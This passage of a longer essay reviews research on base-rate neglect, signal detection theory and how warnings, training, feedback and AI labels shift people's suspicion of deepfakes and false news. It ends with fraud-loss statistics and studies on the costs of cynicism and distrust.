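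The belief can be corrected, at least for a while. In a third study, of 611 people, those who learned the true figures felt more positive and saw less moral decline in the country than those who read about Reddit's history. The two groups did not differ in cynicism or general trust in human nature.

### Knowing the share and ignoring it

A person who knows p may still fail to use it. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect, and Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky produced its best-known demonstrations. In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), they showed people short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a set of 100. They told one group that the set described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told the other group the reverse. Participants then estimated the probability that each man was an engineer.

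The two groups gave nearly the same answers, averaging 50% and 55%. The prior odds were 3 to 7 for the first group and 7 to 3 for the second, so by Bayes' rule their odds for any one sketch should have differed by a factor of (7/3)², or about 5.4. If the correct answer for a sketch was 50% in the first group, it was about 84% in the second.

Kahneman and Tversky wrote one sketch to be uninformative. It described Dick, a married man of 30 with high ability, whose colleagues liked him. Without a sketch, participants correctly answered 30% in one group and 70% in the other. After reading about Dick, both groups typically said 50%, ignoring the base rate they had been given.

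A listener who hears a perfect voice clone is in the same position, since hearing the voice should leave the probability of a fake at p. If she thinks "I can't tell, so it's fifty-fifty", she has replaced p with 50%. That is fifty times too high if 1% of such calls are fabricated, and much too low if the caller wants gift cards and the true figure is 94%.

In Tversky and Kahneman's taxicab problem, a cab hits someone at night in a city where 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue, and tests show that the witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. Asked how likely it is that the cab was Blue, people most often answer 80%. But of 100 cabs, the witness would correctly call 12 of the 15 Blue ones Blue and wrongly call 17 of the 85 Green ones Blue, so only 12 of the 29 cabs called Blue, or 41%, would be Blue. The same calculation applies when a detector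 that is right 80% of the time flags a photograph from a class in which 15% are fabricated.

People do not always ignore base rates. When Tversky and Kahneman changed the story so that the two companies were equally large but Green cabs caused 85% of the accidents, people gave more weight to the 85%, which now seemed to explain something about the drivers. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, found that participants used the base rate more when they drew the engineer and lawyer sketches from an urn themselves.

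The psychologist Michael Birnbaum raised a different objection in 1983, using signal detection theory. The answer of 41% assumes that the witness has the same hit and false-alarm rates on the street as in the test. If the test used equal numbers of each colour, a witness who knows that Blue cabs are rare in the city might demand better evidence there before saying "Blue". A witness who set the cut-off to make the fewest errors when 15% of cabs are Blue would recognise only about 43% of Blue cabs but mistake only 3% of Green ones for Blue. A report of "Blue" would then be right about 71% of the time.

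A base rate can affect both what a witness decides to report and how far someone else believes the report. Anyone who uses a detector's published accuracy needs to know how common fakes were in the test and whether the detector's maker has since changed the cut-off.

### Counting cases instead of multiplying percentages

Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that much of the difficulty comes from percentages. People learn about the world by meeting cases one at a time, and he thinks they reason better about counts of cases, which he calls natural frequencies. In one of his standard problems, about breast-cancer screening, 1% of women have the disease, the test detects 80% of cases, and 9.6% of healthy women also test positive. In natural frequencies, 10 of every 1,000 women have the disease and 8 of them test positive, along with 95 of the 990 healthy women. The counts make it much easier to see that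 only 8 of 103 positive results are correct.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, gave 60 students 15 problems of this type. The students reasoned correctly in 16% of cases when the problems used percentages and in 46% when they used natural frequencies.

Later tests found an effect in the same direction but lower scores. *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2017) pooled 35 articles and found that the average rose from about 4% correct to about 24% when problems gave counts instead of percentages. Diagrams and simpler wording helped further. Most people still fail, and Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) found that some of them translate the counts back into percentages and then get stuck.

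A bank or newsroom that wants staff to understand an alarm would do better to write "of every 40 calls we flag, 16 are fabricated" than to quote a hit rate and a base rate, because most readers can understand that sentence without calculating anything. Someone still has to count how many of the flagged calls were fabricated.

### Believing by default

In ordinary conversation, people rarely estimate p. The communication researcher Timothy Levine proposed in *Truth-Default Theory* (2014) that people believe what they hear unless something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive to lie, odd behaviour, a story that contradicts itself or the known facts, or a warning from someone else. Levine argues that believing by default serves people well because most messages are honest and a few people tell many of the lies. When Serota, Levine and Boster (2010) surveyed 1,000 Americans, 60% said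 they had told no lies in the past day, and about 5% accounted for nearly half of the lies. The false news on Facebook came from a similarly small group.

Most experiments on fakes ask people whether a clip is real, which makes them suspicious and stops them from assuming, as they normally would, that it is genuine. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) avoided this in the last of the five experiments in *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video*. They gave 200 people speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump, half of them fabricated, and asked only what came to mind. Participants voiced suspicion about 32% of the fabricated videos with sound and 6% of the genuine ones. When they had only the sound, the figures were 13% and 9%. In another of the experiments, participants were asked directly whether such speeches were fabricated, and they judged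 74% of the videos with sound correctly.

By the earlier formulas, the suspicions about videos correspond to a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about 1. These viewers could partly tell fabricated videos from genuine ones, but they needed a lot of evidence before they mentioned a doubt. Some may have had doubts they did not write down, so the true criterion was probably less extreme.

The psychologist Chris Street disputes that people believe by default. In *ALIED: Humans as Adaptive Lie Detectors* (2015), Street argues that people without good clues make an informed guess from the context, and usually guess "honest" because most people are. The two theories predict the same behaviour among friends, but Street's theory predicts that the same people will lean towards disbelief where they expect lies, even if nothing in the message itself makes them suspicious.

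Park and Levine (2001) worked out how a fixed lean affects accuracy:

accuracy = share honest × accuracy on truths + share deceptive × accuracy on lies

In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) pooled the research on lie detection and found that people correctly judge about 61% of truths and 47% of lies. If half of the messages are lies, overall accuracy is 54%. Because people tend to believe what they are told, accuracy rises to about 60% if one in ten messages is a lie and falls to about 48% if nine in ten are.

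The formula gives a straight line only if accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies both stay constant as the share of lies changes. Levine, Kim, Park and Hughes (2006) tested this with eight shares of honest messages, and accuracy rose in a nearly straight line as the share increased. If the judges had shifted their answers towards whichever kind of message was more common, as the best judge would, the line would have curved upwards at both ends. They seem to have judged each message in much the same way however common lies were.

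### When fakes become rarer or more common

In two experiments with deepfakes, people changed their threshold for calling something fake when the share of fakes changed, though in opposite directions in the two experiments. The fakes in both are too old to show how well people can detect current ones, but the results are still useful evidence of how people adjust.

Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2024), in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility to Deepfakes*, showed silent 12-second clips of faces to groups of 180 people. Each person judged 100 clips and learned after each one whether their answer was right. Half of the clips were fake in one group and a fifth in another.

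| Share of fakes | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 28% | 1.29 | −0.01 |
| 20% | 55% | 16% | 1.19 | 0.48 |

When fakes were rarer, people missed many more of them. They had become less willing to say "fake", but could apparently still tell real from fake about as well as before, since the small fall in d′ was not statistically significant. Showing only two seconds of each clip, blurring it or making viewers count digits at the same time also lowered the hit rate, to 65–67%, mainly by making fakes harder to see.

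The second group's criterion shifted in the right direction, even though its hit rate was lower. When a fifth of the clips were fake, the group judged about 78% correctly. With the first group's hit and false-alarm rates, it would have judged about 72% correctly, and calling every clip real would have scored 80%. If the two errors are equally bad, the best criterion is a c of about 1.2, so the group moved roughly 40% of the way there.

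Making fakes rarer had little effect on detection when their flaws were obvious. Josephs and colleagues also tested clips in which software had exaggerated the flaws in the fakes, so that the faces rippled and warped. People recognised 95% of these fakes, whether fakes made up half of the clips or a fifth.

Groh and colleagues found the opposite shift, with people less ready to call a speech fabricated when fabrication was more common. In their third experiment, 1,006 people each judged 20 political speeches, presented as text, sound, silent video or video with sound. Some participants saw 4 fabricated speeches and the others saw 16. The researchers told nobody the share and gave no feedback until the end. People who saw 16 fakes were 7.2 percentage points more accurate on genuine speeches than people who saw 4, and 5.8 points less accurate on fabricated ones.

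The shift was small, a little under 0.2 in c if the rates were near the middle of the scale. But the best judge would have moved far in the other direction. Groh and colleagues suggest that people do not expect a very high share of fakes and so are reluctant to keep answering "fake".

### What feedback changes

Feedback is the most obvious reason for the difference. A person who learns the truth after each of 100 clips will soon notice that most are real, even if nobody tells them. Josephs and colleagues do not report telling participants the share of fakes, so the participants may have learned it entirely from feedback. Groh and colleagues' participants could estimate the share only from their own answers, many of which were wrong. Their accuracy did not change as they saw more speeches.

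Neither experiment compared people with and without feedback, and the two differ in other ways. One used strangers' faces and the other used famous politicians, whose views gave people an extra clue. One gave people 100 items to learn from and the other gave them 20.

Research on simpler judgments makes feedback a more convincing explanation. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (Levari et al., 2018), people saw hundreds of dots ranging from very purple to very blue and judged whether each was blue. As blue dots gradually became rare, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This happened even when they were warned about the effect or paid to resist it. When threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rare, participants likewise widened those categories to include milder cases.

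Studies of visual search had long found the reverse. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), for example, people looking for tools in pictures of luggage missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) brought the two findings together in *Feedback Moderates the Effect of Prevalence on Perceptual Decisions* by varying both how common blue dots were and whether people were told if they were right. As blue dots grew rare, people became less willing to say "blue" if they got feedback, like the viewers in Josephs and colleagues' experiment, and more willing if they didn't, like Levari's participants. Groh and colleagues' result fits the pattern without feedback.

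| Experiment | Feedback | When the target is rarer, people say it is present |
|---|---|---|
| Josephs and colleagues, deepfake faces | After every clip | Less readily |
| Groh and colleagues, political speeches | None until the end | More readily |
| Levari and colleagues, dots, faces and proposals | None | More readily |
| Lyu and colleagues, dots | With and without | Less readily with feedback, more readily without |

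If the pattern holds for fakes outside the laboratory, users who never learn whether they were right might start to call retouched portraits and heavily filtered sunset photos fake once a platform has deleted nearly all fabricated pictures. If fabricated pictures became the majority, the same users might call only the crudest ones fake.

Outside the laboratory, the feedback people get also depends on the kind of mistake. A grandmother who pays a scammer usually finds out, but one who hangs up on her real grandson may not learn of it for weeks, if ever. If she judges by the errors she hears about, she will always think she should be more suspicious, whatever p is. Pictures are closer to the opposite case. A reader who believes a fabricated photograph of a storm loses no money and may never discover the error, so she has no reason to raise her estimate of p. Random checks, as described earlier,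 would reveal both kinds of mistake.

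## What warnings, training and labels do to suspicion

Warnings, training and labels can help people catch more fakes in two ways. They can raise sensitivity, so that people tell fabricated items from genuine ones better, or they can just move the criterion, so that people doubt more items of both kinds. Much of the research concerns true and false news rather than fabricated recordings, but the same measures apply if a false story called false counts as a hit and a true story called false counts as a false alarm.

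### Why a test needs genuine items

Suppose two schools each run a course on spotting false news. Before the courses, pupils at both schools reject 60% of false stories and 30% of true ones.

| | False stories rejected | True stories rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both schools before | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| School A after | 75% | 46% | 0.78 | −0.29 |
| School B after | 75% | 30% | 1.20 | −0.08 |

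School A's pupils have only become more suspicious of all stories, true and false alike. If 50 of every 1,000 stories they read are false, they will now reject about 8 more false stories and about 150 more true ones. A researcher who tested the pupils only on false stories would wrongly conclude that both courses worked equally well.

Many researchers do test both true and false stories, then subtract one average rating from the other to measure "discernment". Altay and Pfänder, in *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?*, point out that this measure mixes sensitivity with bias. For example, a very trusting pupil who rejects 11% of false stories and 2.3% of true ones has almost the same d′ as the pupils in the first row, but subtraction gives this pupil 9 points and the others 30. A warning that only made this pupil more suspicious could therefore seem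 to triple the pupil's discernment.

### Fact-checks, tips and news coverage

In 2022, Hoes and colleagues tested three common interventions on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The treatment groups read two posts on an imitation Facebook page, which contained fact-checks, tips for judging news, or news coverage of misinformation. Each intervention had a usual version and one designed to cause less doubt. Everyone, including a control group, then rated the accuracy of three true statements and two that the researchers had made up.

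The table shows how much each intervention changed the average ratings compared with the control group. "None" means no statistically significant effect.

| What people read | Belief in false claims, US | Doubt of true claims, US | Belief in false claims, Poland | Doubt of true claims, Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check stressing who made the claim | −0.35 | +0.11 | −0.21 | None |
| Fact-check stressing the claim itself | −0.37 | None | −0.29 | +0.16 |
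| Tips for spotting misinformation | −0.14 | None | None | None |
| Tips for spotting biased news | None | +0.10 | None | +0.16 |
| Usual coverage of misinformation | −0.14 | +0.13 | None | +0.13 |
| Coverage that says misinformation is rare | −0.27 | +0.13 | None | +0.14 |

None of the effects in Hong Kong was significant, perhaps because the participants there were younger. Hoes and colleagues measured discernment by subtracting the ratings of false items from those of true ones, rather than by calculating d′. By that measure, only the two fact-checks in the United States improved discernment, and the usual news coverage made it worse in Poland.

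A small increase in doubt can do a lot of harm because most news is true. In the United States, the usual coverage of misinformation lowered belief in false and true claims by almost the same amount. If one story in 20 is false and the two errors are equally bad, the harm from doubting true stories would be about 17 times the benefit from doubting false ones.

The experiment may overstate or understate the effects in everyday life. More than a third of participants failed a check on whether they had taken in the posts, and all the effects had disappeared when the researchers questioned the Americans again a week later. But outside the experiment, people may see coverage of misinformation every week, which could renew the effects.

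### Warnings about AI

*Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) tested a warning about AI on 897 Canadian adults in November 2023. One group watched a two-minute video about how people can use ChatGPT and Midjourney to fabricate a news story, with a photograph, about Vladimir Putin being convicted of war crimes. A second group watched a video about making AI art, and a third watched nothing. All three groups then judged whether the events in eight news items had happened. Four of the items were genuine, and four were AI-generated and false.

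The group that watched the disinformation video had 16% higher odds of calling an item fake than the group that watched nothing, a difference of about 4 percentage points. The increase was similar for genuine and false items. Average d′ was almost the same in the two groups (0.14 and 0.12), so the video did not make people noticeably better at telling genuine items from false ones.

Average c was −0.22 after the disinformation video and −0.07 without a video, but c did not differ significantly among the three groups. The evidence for greater suspicion therefore comes from the analysis of individual answers. The art video's effect fell between the other two, and the researchers could not distinguish it from either.

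Most people who watched the disinformation video said that it scared them and that they no longer knew "what to believe". Levine's truth-default theory would predict this, since a warning gives people a reason to start questioning what they see. But the video contained no advice on how to recognise a fake, so it didn't help viewers decide what to suspect.

*Deepfake Detection With and Without Content Warnings* (Lewis, Vu and colleagues, 2023) found a similar problem with video. In the first experiment, where viewers received no warning, 32.9% of those who saw a deepfake noticed something out of the ordinary, compared with 34.1% of those who saw only authentic videos, which gives a d′ of about zero.

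In the second experiment, the researchers warned people that at least one of five videos was a deepfake. Only 21.6% picked the deepfake and nothing else, and the rest all selected at least one genuine video. Someone choosing one video at random would be right 20% of the time. The warning justified more suspicion, because it meant the base rate was at least one in five, but it contained no information about which video to suspect.

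CESS, the Oxford research centre that worked on the project with the Royal Society, concludes that a warning does not help people see a deepfake's flaws for themselves. They have to trust whoever issues it, and some may dismiss the warning as politically motivated.

### The dispute over inoculation

Some psychologists try to prepare people for misinformation with "inoculation", also known as prebunking. They warn people about misleading content, show them weak examples of it and explain the techniques it uses, often in an online game. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* recounts a dispute over whether this improves people's judgment or just makes them more suspicious.

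In 2023, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham applied signal detection theory to earlier studies of inoculation games. They found that players became more likely to call all kinds of news false, but no better at telling true from false. Supporters of inoculation replied with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025). It combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos made people better at telling true from false without making them more sceptical overall.

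Stafford was partly persuaded, but noted that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If the false stories were unrealistically easy to recognise, for example, every experiment would have the same flaw, and adding more like them would not fix it.

*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* combined 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and reached a different conclusion. According to its supplementary tables, inoculation changed d′ by 0.00 and media-literacy training raised it by 0.08, but neither effect was clearly different from zero. Both interventions moved the criterion by about 0.1 towards "false". Paying people for correct answers raised d′ by 0.20 and had no clear effect on the criterion, so people may have some ability that they don't use without a reason to try.

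The estimate for inoculation comes from only 729 inoculated people and has a margin of error of about ±0.13, so both analyses are compatible with a small improvement in discrimination. They still conflict on whether inoculation also makes people more suspicious.

### Training with examples and feedback

Kamali and colleagues gave 32 US intelligence analysts more specific help, in a 30-minute session with an expert. The analysts judged 40 images before the session and 40 others after it. The expert showed them 50 AI-generated images and pointed out flaws such as impossible hands, waxy skin, garbled lettering and shadows that fell the wrong way. The session also included seven real photographs with oddities such as compression marks, so that analysts would not treat every oddity as a sign of AI.

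The analysts' d′ rose by 0.36. Their c fell by 0.12, a shift towards answering "AI-generated" that may be due to chance. The paper gives only these changes, but its other figures imply that d′ rose from about 1.1 to 1.5 and c fell from about −0.2 to −0.3.

Kamali and colleagues also report that accuracy rose by 9 percentage points overall and by 14 points on real photographs. Both figures appear to be wrong. Half of the analysts judged one set of images before the training and a second set after it, and the other half judged the sets in the reverse order. Averaging the two groups' improvements would cancel out any difference in difficulty between the sets. The researchers instead subtracted one group's improvement from the other's, which cancels out the effect of the training and leaves the difference in difficulty.

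Averaging gives an overall gain of 5 or 6 points, with gains of about 8 points on AI-generated images and 3 on real photographs. These smaller gains also fit the reported changes in d′ and c. The analysts became better at telling the images apart and did not reject more real photographs. But no group took both tests without the training, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

Other training has had a less favourable effect on judgments of real images. Kamali and colleagues describe a study by Chen and colleagues in which training raised accuracy on AI-generated faces by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real faces by 5. They also describe a study by Bray and colleagues in which a written checklist of visual clues, without example pictures or feedback, produced no significant improvement.

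Feedback seems to help people recognise genuine items. Leder, Schellinger and Maertens (2024), in *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation for gamified inoculation interventions*, added practice with feedback to two inoculation games. The supplementary tables give players' average ratings of how reliable false and real news was:

| Game | Feedback | False news, before and after | Real news, before and after |
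|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmony Square* | No | 2.75, 2.37 | 3.94, 3.57 |
| *Harmony Square* | Yes | 2.73, 2.54 | 3.95, 4.72 |
| *Bad News* | No | 2.80, 2.45 | 5.37, 5.11 |
| *Bad News* | Yes | 2.69, 2.51 | 5.33, 5.50 |

Without feedback, people who played *Harmony Square* lowered their ratings of false and real news by almost the same amount. With feedback, they lowered their ratings of false news less but raised those of real news substantially. If the test had included only false news, the version without feedback would have looked better in both games.

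### How long the gains last

People forget what they learn, and fakes change. Kamali and colleagues cite a study in which Facebook's tips for spotting false news improved Americans' discernment at first, but the effect did not last. Leder and colleagues had better results with a game that included feedback. In their first experiment, players' average rating of false news had fallen from 3.41 to 2.71 a week after the game, while their rating of real news was almost unchanged.

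Neuroscience News reports that inoculation against misinformation lasted longer when researchers refreshed people's memory of what they had learned. Reminding people only of the threat had no measurable benefit. Those reminders may have given people a reason to be suspicious without helping them remember how to apply that suspicion.

A clue can also become useless while people still remember it. As generators improve, badly formed hands and odd-sounding voices become weaker evidence of a fake, and normal hands become less reassuring. People who learned to check hands on older pictures may still trust any picture with normal hands, and so accept too many fakes.

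The analysts trained and were tested on images from Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion, and they took the second test straight after the session. The result therefore does not show how well they would do months later or on images from a newer generator. Training people to spot visual flaws probably needs frequent updates, and it will stop working for any kind of content whose flaws people can no longer see. Advice about what scammers ask for should last longer, because scammers will still need to get money from people, however good the software becomes.

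### Doubt about unwelcome truths

The psychologists Gawronski, Nahon and Ng argue that many interventions address the wrong problem. In their view, people are quite good at telling true news from false, and they reject true stories that conflict with their politics more often than they accept false stories that support their politics.

They illustrate this with an imaginary reader. She rejects 50% of false stories and 10% of true ones when they suit her politics, but 90% and 50% when they conflict with her politics. Her d′ is 1.28 in both cases, but her c is 0.64 for welcome stories and −0.64 for unwelcome ones. A researcher who averaged the two values of c would find no bias.

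Someone who applies a general warning about fakes only to unwelcome stories will reject even more of the unwelcome stories that are true. Gawronski, Nahon and Ng, in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, therefore recommend choosing an intervention to fit the cause of people's errors. People who cannot tell true from false need a different remedy from people who hold unwelcome stories to a stricter standard.

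Evidence from 194,438 participants in 40 countries supports part of their case. Pfänder and Altay (2025) combined 67 papers in *Spotting false news and doubting true news* and found that people rated true news as more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations on average, and were better at recognising false news than true news. Gawronski and colleagues cite an earlier review with a much larger difference, 2.9 standard deviations, but the newer figure is based on far more people.

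Other psychologists, including Pennycook and Rand, argue that political bias is not the main reason people believe false news. They reason that such bias would make people worse at telling true from false when stories suit their politics, which the data do not show. Gawronski and colleagues reply that the bias affects the criterion, so it need not reduce discrimination, as their example of an imaginary reader shows.

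Using a stricter criterion for unwelcome stories can also be rational. By Bayes' rule, a reader who has good reason to think a claim is unlikely should need stronger evidence before believing it. Her double standard is a mistake only if her earlier beliefs were unjustified or she gives them too much weight. Gawronski and colleagues accept that researchers do not yet know what causes the difference in criterion.

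Their argument applies less well to fabricated recordings. A reader can compare a headline with what she knows about the world, but a short voice clone may contain nothing she can check that way. Gawronski and colleagues also point out that people who can tell true from false when asked often don't use that ability when deciding what to share, so discrimination in sharing is close to zero.

### Labels and the content without them

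A label on AI-generated content can give people information they could not get by looking. It also changes what they should believe about unlabeled content. How much their beliefs should change depends on how many AI-generated items get labels and which ones.

Suppose a platform carries 900 real photographs, 90 harmless AI-generated pictures, and 10 AI-generated pictures meant to deceive. The platform relies mainly on creators to declare their use of AI, so it labels 60 of the harmless ones but only 1 of the deceptive ones.

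| | All pictures | Labelled pictures | Unlabelled pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,000 | 61 | 939 |
| AI-generated | 10% | 100% | 4.2% |
| AI-generated and deceptive | 1% | 1.6% | 0.96% |

An unlabelled picture is less than half as likely to be AI-generated as a picture chosen at random, but almost exactly as likely to be deceptive. Viewers who take a missing label as a sign of honesty will therefore be too trusting. Only one of the 61 labelled pictures is deceptive, so treating the label as a sign of deception would be wrong for the other 60.

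Experiments suggest that people treat the absence of a warning as a sign that content is true. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues attached fact-checkers' warnings to some false headlines. People believed those headlines less than a control group did, but they believed the headlines without warnings more. When the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, the extra trust in unmarked headlines disappeared. People could then see that nobody had checked the unmarked headlines.

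Höltervennhoff and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with AI labels in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, a survey experiment with more than 1,300 people in the United States and the European Union. Labels on AI-generated images made the accompanying claims less credible to participants, whether the claims were true or false. When labels were in use, people also found false claims more credible if they came with human-made images. Those images were correctly unlabeled, but a real photograph can accompany a false claim.

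Labels can therefore make people doubt some items too much and trust others too much. A study that measures only how people respond to labelled fakes would miss both effects.

Clark and Lewandowsky report in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* that deepfake videos can still influence viewers who have received a warning. The design of the warning label may matter, but Zheng, Gui and Ou (2026) note in *Combating deepfakes* that few researchers have studied how particular features affect people's responses to deepfakes.

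### Designing help that does not spread doubt

The best-supported way to avoid general doubt is to let people practise on both genuine and fabricated items and tell them when they are wrong. This feedback matters most when they mistake genuine items for fakes, because people seldom discover those errors in ordinary life. A lesson does not need equal numbers of each, since the analysts saw seven times as many AI-generated images as real ones and still did not reject more real photographs. But a lesson that shows only fakes cannot teach people which oddities also occur in genuine content.

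Telling people the base rate cannot improve their d′, but it can help them choose a better criterion. In the experiment by Hoes and colleagues, saying only that misinformation is rare did not prevent extra doubt. They suggest that giving an actual number might work better.

Advice about checking sources should stay useful longer than advice about spotting visual flaws, but it has to be specific. Kamali and colleagues cite research by Aslett and colleagues, who found that searching online to check a false story can make people more likely to believe it. Telling people to "look it up" may therefore be poor advice if they do not know which results to trust.

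The most useful warnings include advice on what to do when suspicious. A grandmother who hears only that criminals can clone voices has a new reason to doubt her grandson but no better way to recognise him. She should also be told to call him back on his usual number.

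## Weighing the cost of being deceived against the cost of distrust

More suspicion is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it causes. The harm from deception is easier to measure than the harm from distrust, because victims of fraud often report what they lost.

### What fraud costs and how much of it involves AI

Americans reported losing nearly $21 billion to internet crime in 2025, in just over a million complaints to the FBI, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. More than 22,000 of those complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, as iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports. Complaints that mentioned AI therefore made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of losses. Their average loss was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints.

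Very little of that money went to people imitating relatives. Distress calls in a cloned voice accounted for just over $5 million, compared with $632 million for investment fraud. Older kinds of impersonation cost far more. The FBI lists $3 billion for business email compromise, in which a criminal typically poses as a boss or supplier, $2.1 billion for fake technical and customer support, and $797.9 million for people pretending to be government officials. At most $261 million of that $5.9 billion was labeled AI-related, because the other $632 million in AI-related losses came from investment fraud.

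Investment scams were also the largest category in reports to the FTC, at $7.9 billion, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. The FBI's figure was $8.6 billion. Some victims may report to both agencies, so adding the two totals could count some losses twice.

The $893 million may be lower or higher than what AI has cost. The FBI adds the label "AI related" to another type of crime to record the tool the criminal used. A victim who never learns that a voice was cloned will report an ordinary impersonation, so the best fakes are the least likely to be counted. But a complaint can also mention AI when the fraud would have worked without it, as fake distress calls did before voice cloning.

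Many victims don't report their losses. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that Americans actually lost $148.2 billion to online crime in 2025, including $6.3 billion to fraud that used AI, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both figures are about seven times the FBI's, so the group seems to have multiplied every kind of loss by the same factor. If so, its estimate adds no information about AI's share of losses, which stays at about 4%.

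### Harm that doubt cannot prevent

Some of the damage from being deceived is hard to measure in money. Deborah Del Mastro, for example, lost money and also spent five hours believing that her daughter had been kidnapped. More suspicion could have spared her both.

Suspicion does much less for the victims of sexual deepfakes. Cavedon-Taylor (2025), in *Deepfakes and Democracy*, contrasts the many documented cases of harm to women with the lack of evidence that deepfakes have changed an election. One woman, whom the BBC called Jodie, found fabricated images of herself online after years of harassment. A close friend from university admitted making them and received a suspended prison sentence. In early 2024, fabricated sexual pictures of Taylor Swift spread from an anonymous message board to large social networks.

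Such pictures can do harm even if nobody believes them. Probably few viewers thought the pictures of Swift were real, but Cavedon-Taylor, following Harris, argues that they still made people associate her with the acts they showed. Even if everyone had doubted every picture, that would not have protected her. This harm is a strong reason to stop people from making and sharing the pictures, but a weak reason for viewers to be more suspicious. Doubt matters more when an employer or relative might mistake a picture for a real photograph.

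Cavedon-Taylor cites an analysis which concluded that attempts to influence voters with deepfakes in ten countries in 2023 had little effect on election results. This is only weak evidence that deepfakes don't harm elections, because a small effect on votes would be hard to detect. Cavedon-Taylor's explanation is that politics already contains so much spin and lying that fabricated recordings make little difference, so they might do more damage in a more truthful democracy.

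### Refusals that nobody counts

None of these agencies counts the genuine requests for help that people refuse, but we can roughly estimate how many refusals would do as much harm as cloned-voice scams. Suppose victims of cloned-voice distress calls lost $35 million, seven times the $5 million they reported, and each needless refusal does $200 worth of harm, the figure invented earlier for the grandmother. Then 175,000 needless refusals a year would do as much harm as the scams, or about one for every 840 American households.

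Nobody knows whether the real number is higher or lower. Even a much higher number would not prove that people should be more trusting, because the $35 million does not include the scams that their suspicion already prevents.

### Why distrust corrects itself poorly

As described earlier, people discover misplaced trust more often than misplaced doubt. *Why So Cynical?* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2010) tested whether this difference in feedback keeps people cynical.

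PsyBlog's *The Trust Gap* describes an experiment in which 120 participants each watched 56 short videos of other people and decided whether to trust each person with €7.50. Any money handed over grew to €30, which the other person either shared equally or kept. Participants therefore gained €7.50 by trusting someone who shared and lost €7.50 by trusting someone who didn't. Since mistaken distrust cost as much as mistaken trust, a participant who cared only about money should have trusted anyone more likely than not to share.

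Participants guessed on average that 52% of recipients would share the money, but 80% did. Handing it over was worth €12 on average, so each refusal cost a participant about €4.50.

One group learned what every person had decided, whether or not they had trusted that person. A second group learned a person's decision only if they had handed that person money, as usually happens in life, and a third group learned nothing. With full feedback, the average estimate rose to 71%, and participants trusted people 70% of the time. The other two groups did not learn that they had been too pessimistic. *Trust as a personal resource*, by Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues, reports that full feedback made the bias vanish, but the group's estimate was still 9 points too low.

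It is not obvious why the second group failed to learn. Suppose a participant trusted 25 of the 56 people, and 20 of them shared. If their faces told her nothing about their honesty, those 25 were a fair sample, and she should have expected about 80% of the others to share too. But she may have taken her 20 successes as proof that she could pick out honest people, and assumed that those she refused would have cheated her. A grandmother who hangs up on ten callers can likewise believe she avoided ten scams, even if some of the calls were genuine.

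We can't use the game to estimate how many callers are honest. The people in the videos weren't there to cheat anyone, whereas a scammer chooses whom to call and what to say. But people who answer phone calls face the same problem of learning from one-sided feedback.

People also trust strangers more than their own beliefs would justify. *Trust versus Rationality*, by Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, describes two experiments in which participants estimated a 45% and a 59% chance that a stranger would repay their trust. They said they would need a 62% or 75% chance of winning to risk the money on a lottery. By their own standards, only 30% should have trusted the stranger, but 64% and 56% did.

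Dunning and colleagues explain this by a social norm against implying that someone is dishonest. The norm made participants better off, because 79% and 90% of the strangers repaid them. But it may also help scammers, because their victims can feel rude asking for proof.

### Whether cynics do worse

Outside the laboratory, the evidence comes mostly from comparing cynical people with trusting ones. In *Cynical beliefs about human nature and income* (2015), Stavrova and Ehlebracht followed national samples of Americans and Germans for up to nine years. More cynical people went on to earn less, even after adjusting for education, age, gender, health, self-esteem and earlier income. The researchers suggest that cynics miss the gains from cooperation because they avoid working with others or spend too much on monitoring them.

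Stavrova and Ehlebracht also compared 41 countries, according to the University of Cologne, and found that the income penalty for cynicism depended on the society. Pacific Standard's *The High Cost of Cynicism* reports that in countries with many murders, little charitable giving and widespread cynicism, cynics earned as much as other people but no more. This fits the idea that the best threshold for suspicion depends on the base rate, since suspicion does less harm where more people deserve it.

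These are correlations, and the researchers could not control for everything. Someone whose career is stalling may become cynical before it affects their pay. Fetchenhauer and colleagues describe a four-year study of nearly 20,000 Americans in which cynicism and disrespectful treatment each led to more of the other. They also cite a 2025 study by Brandt and colleagues that found no significant link between trust and later income. Thinking that most people are selfish is also different from doubting a particular phone call.

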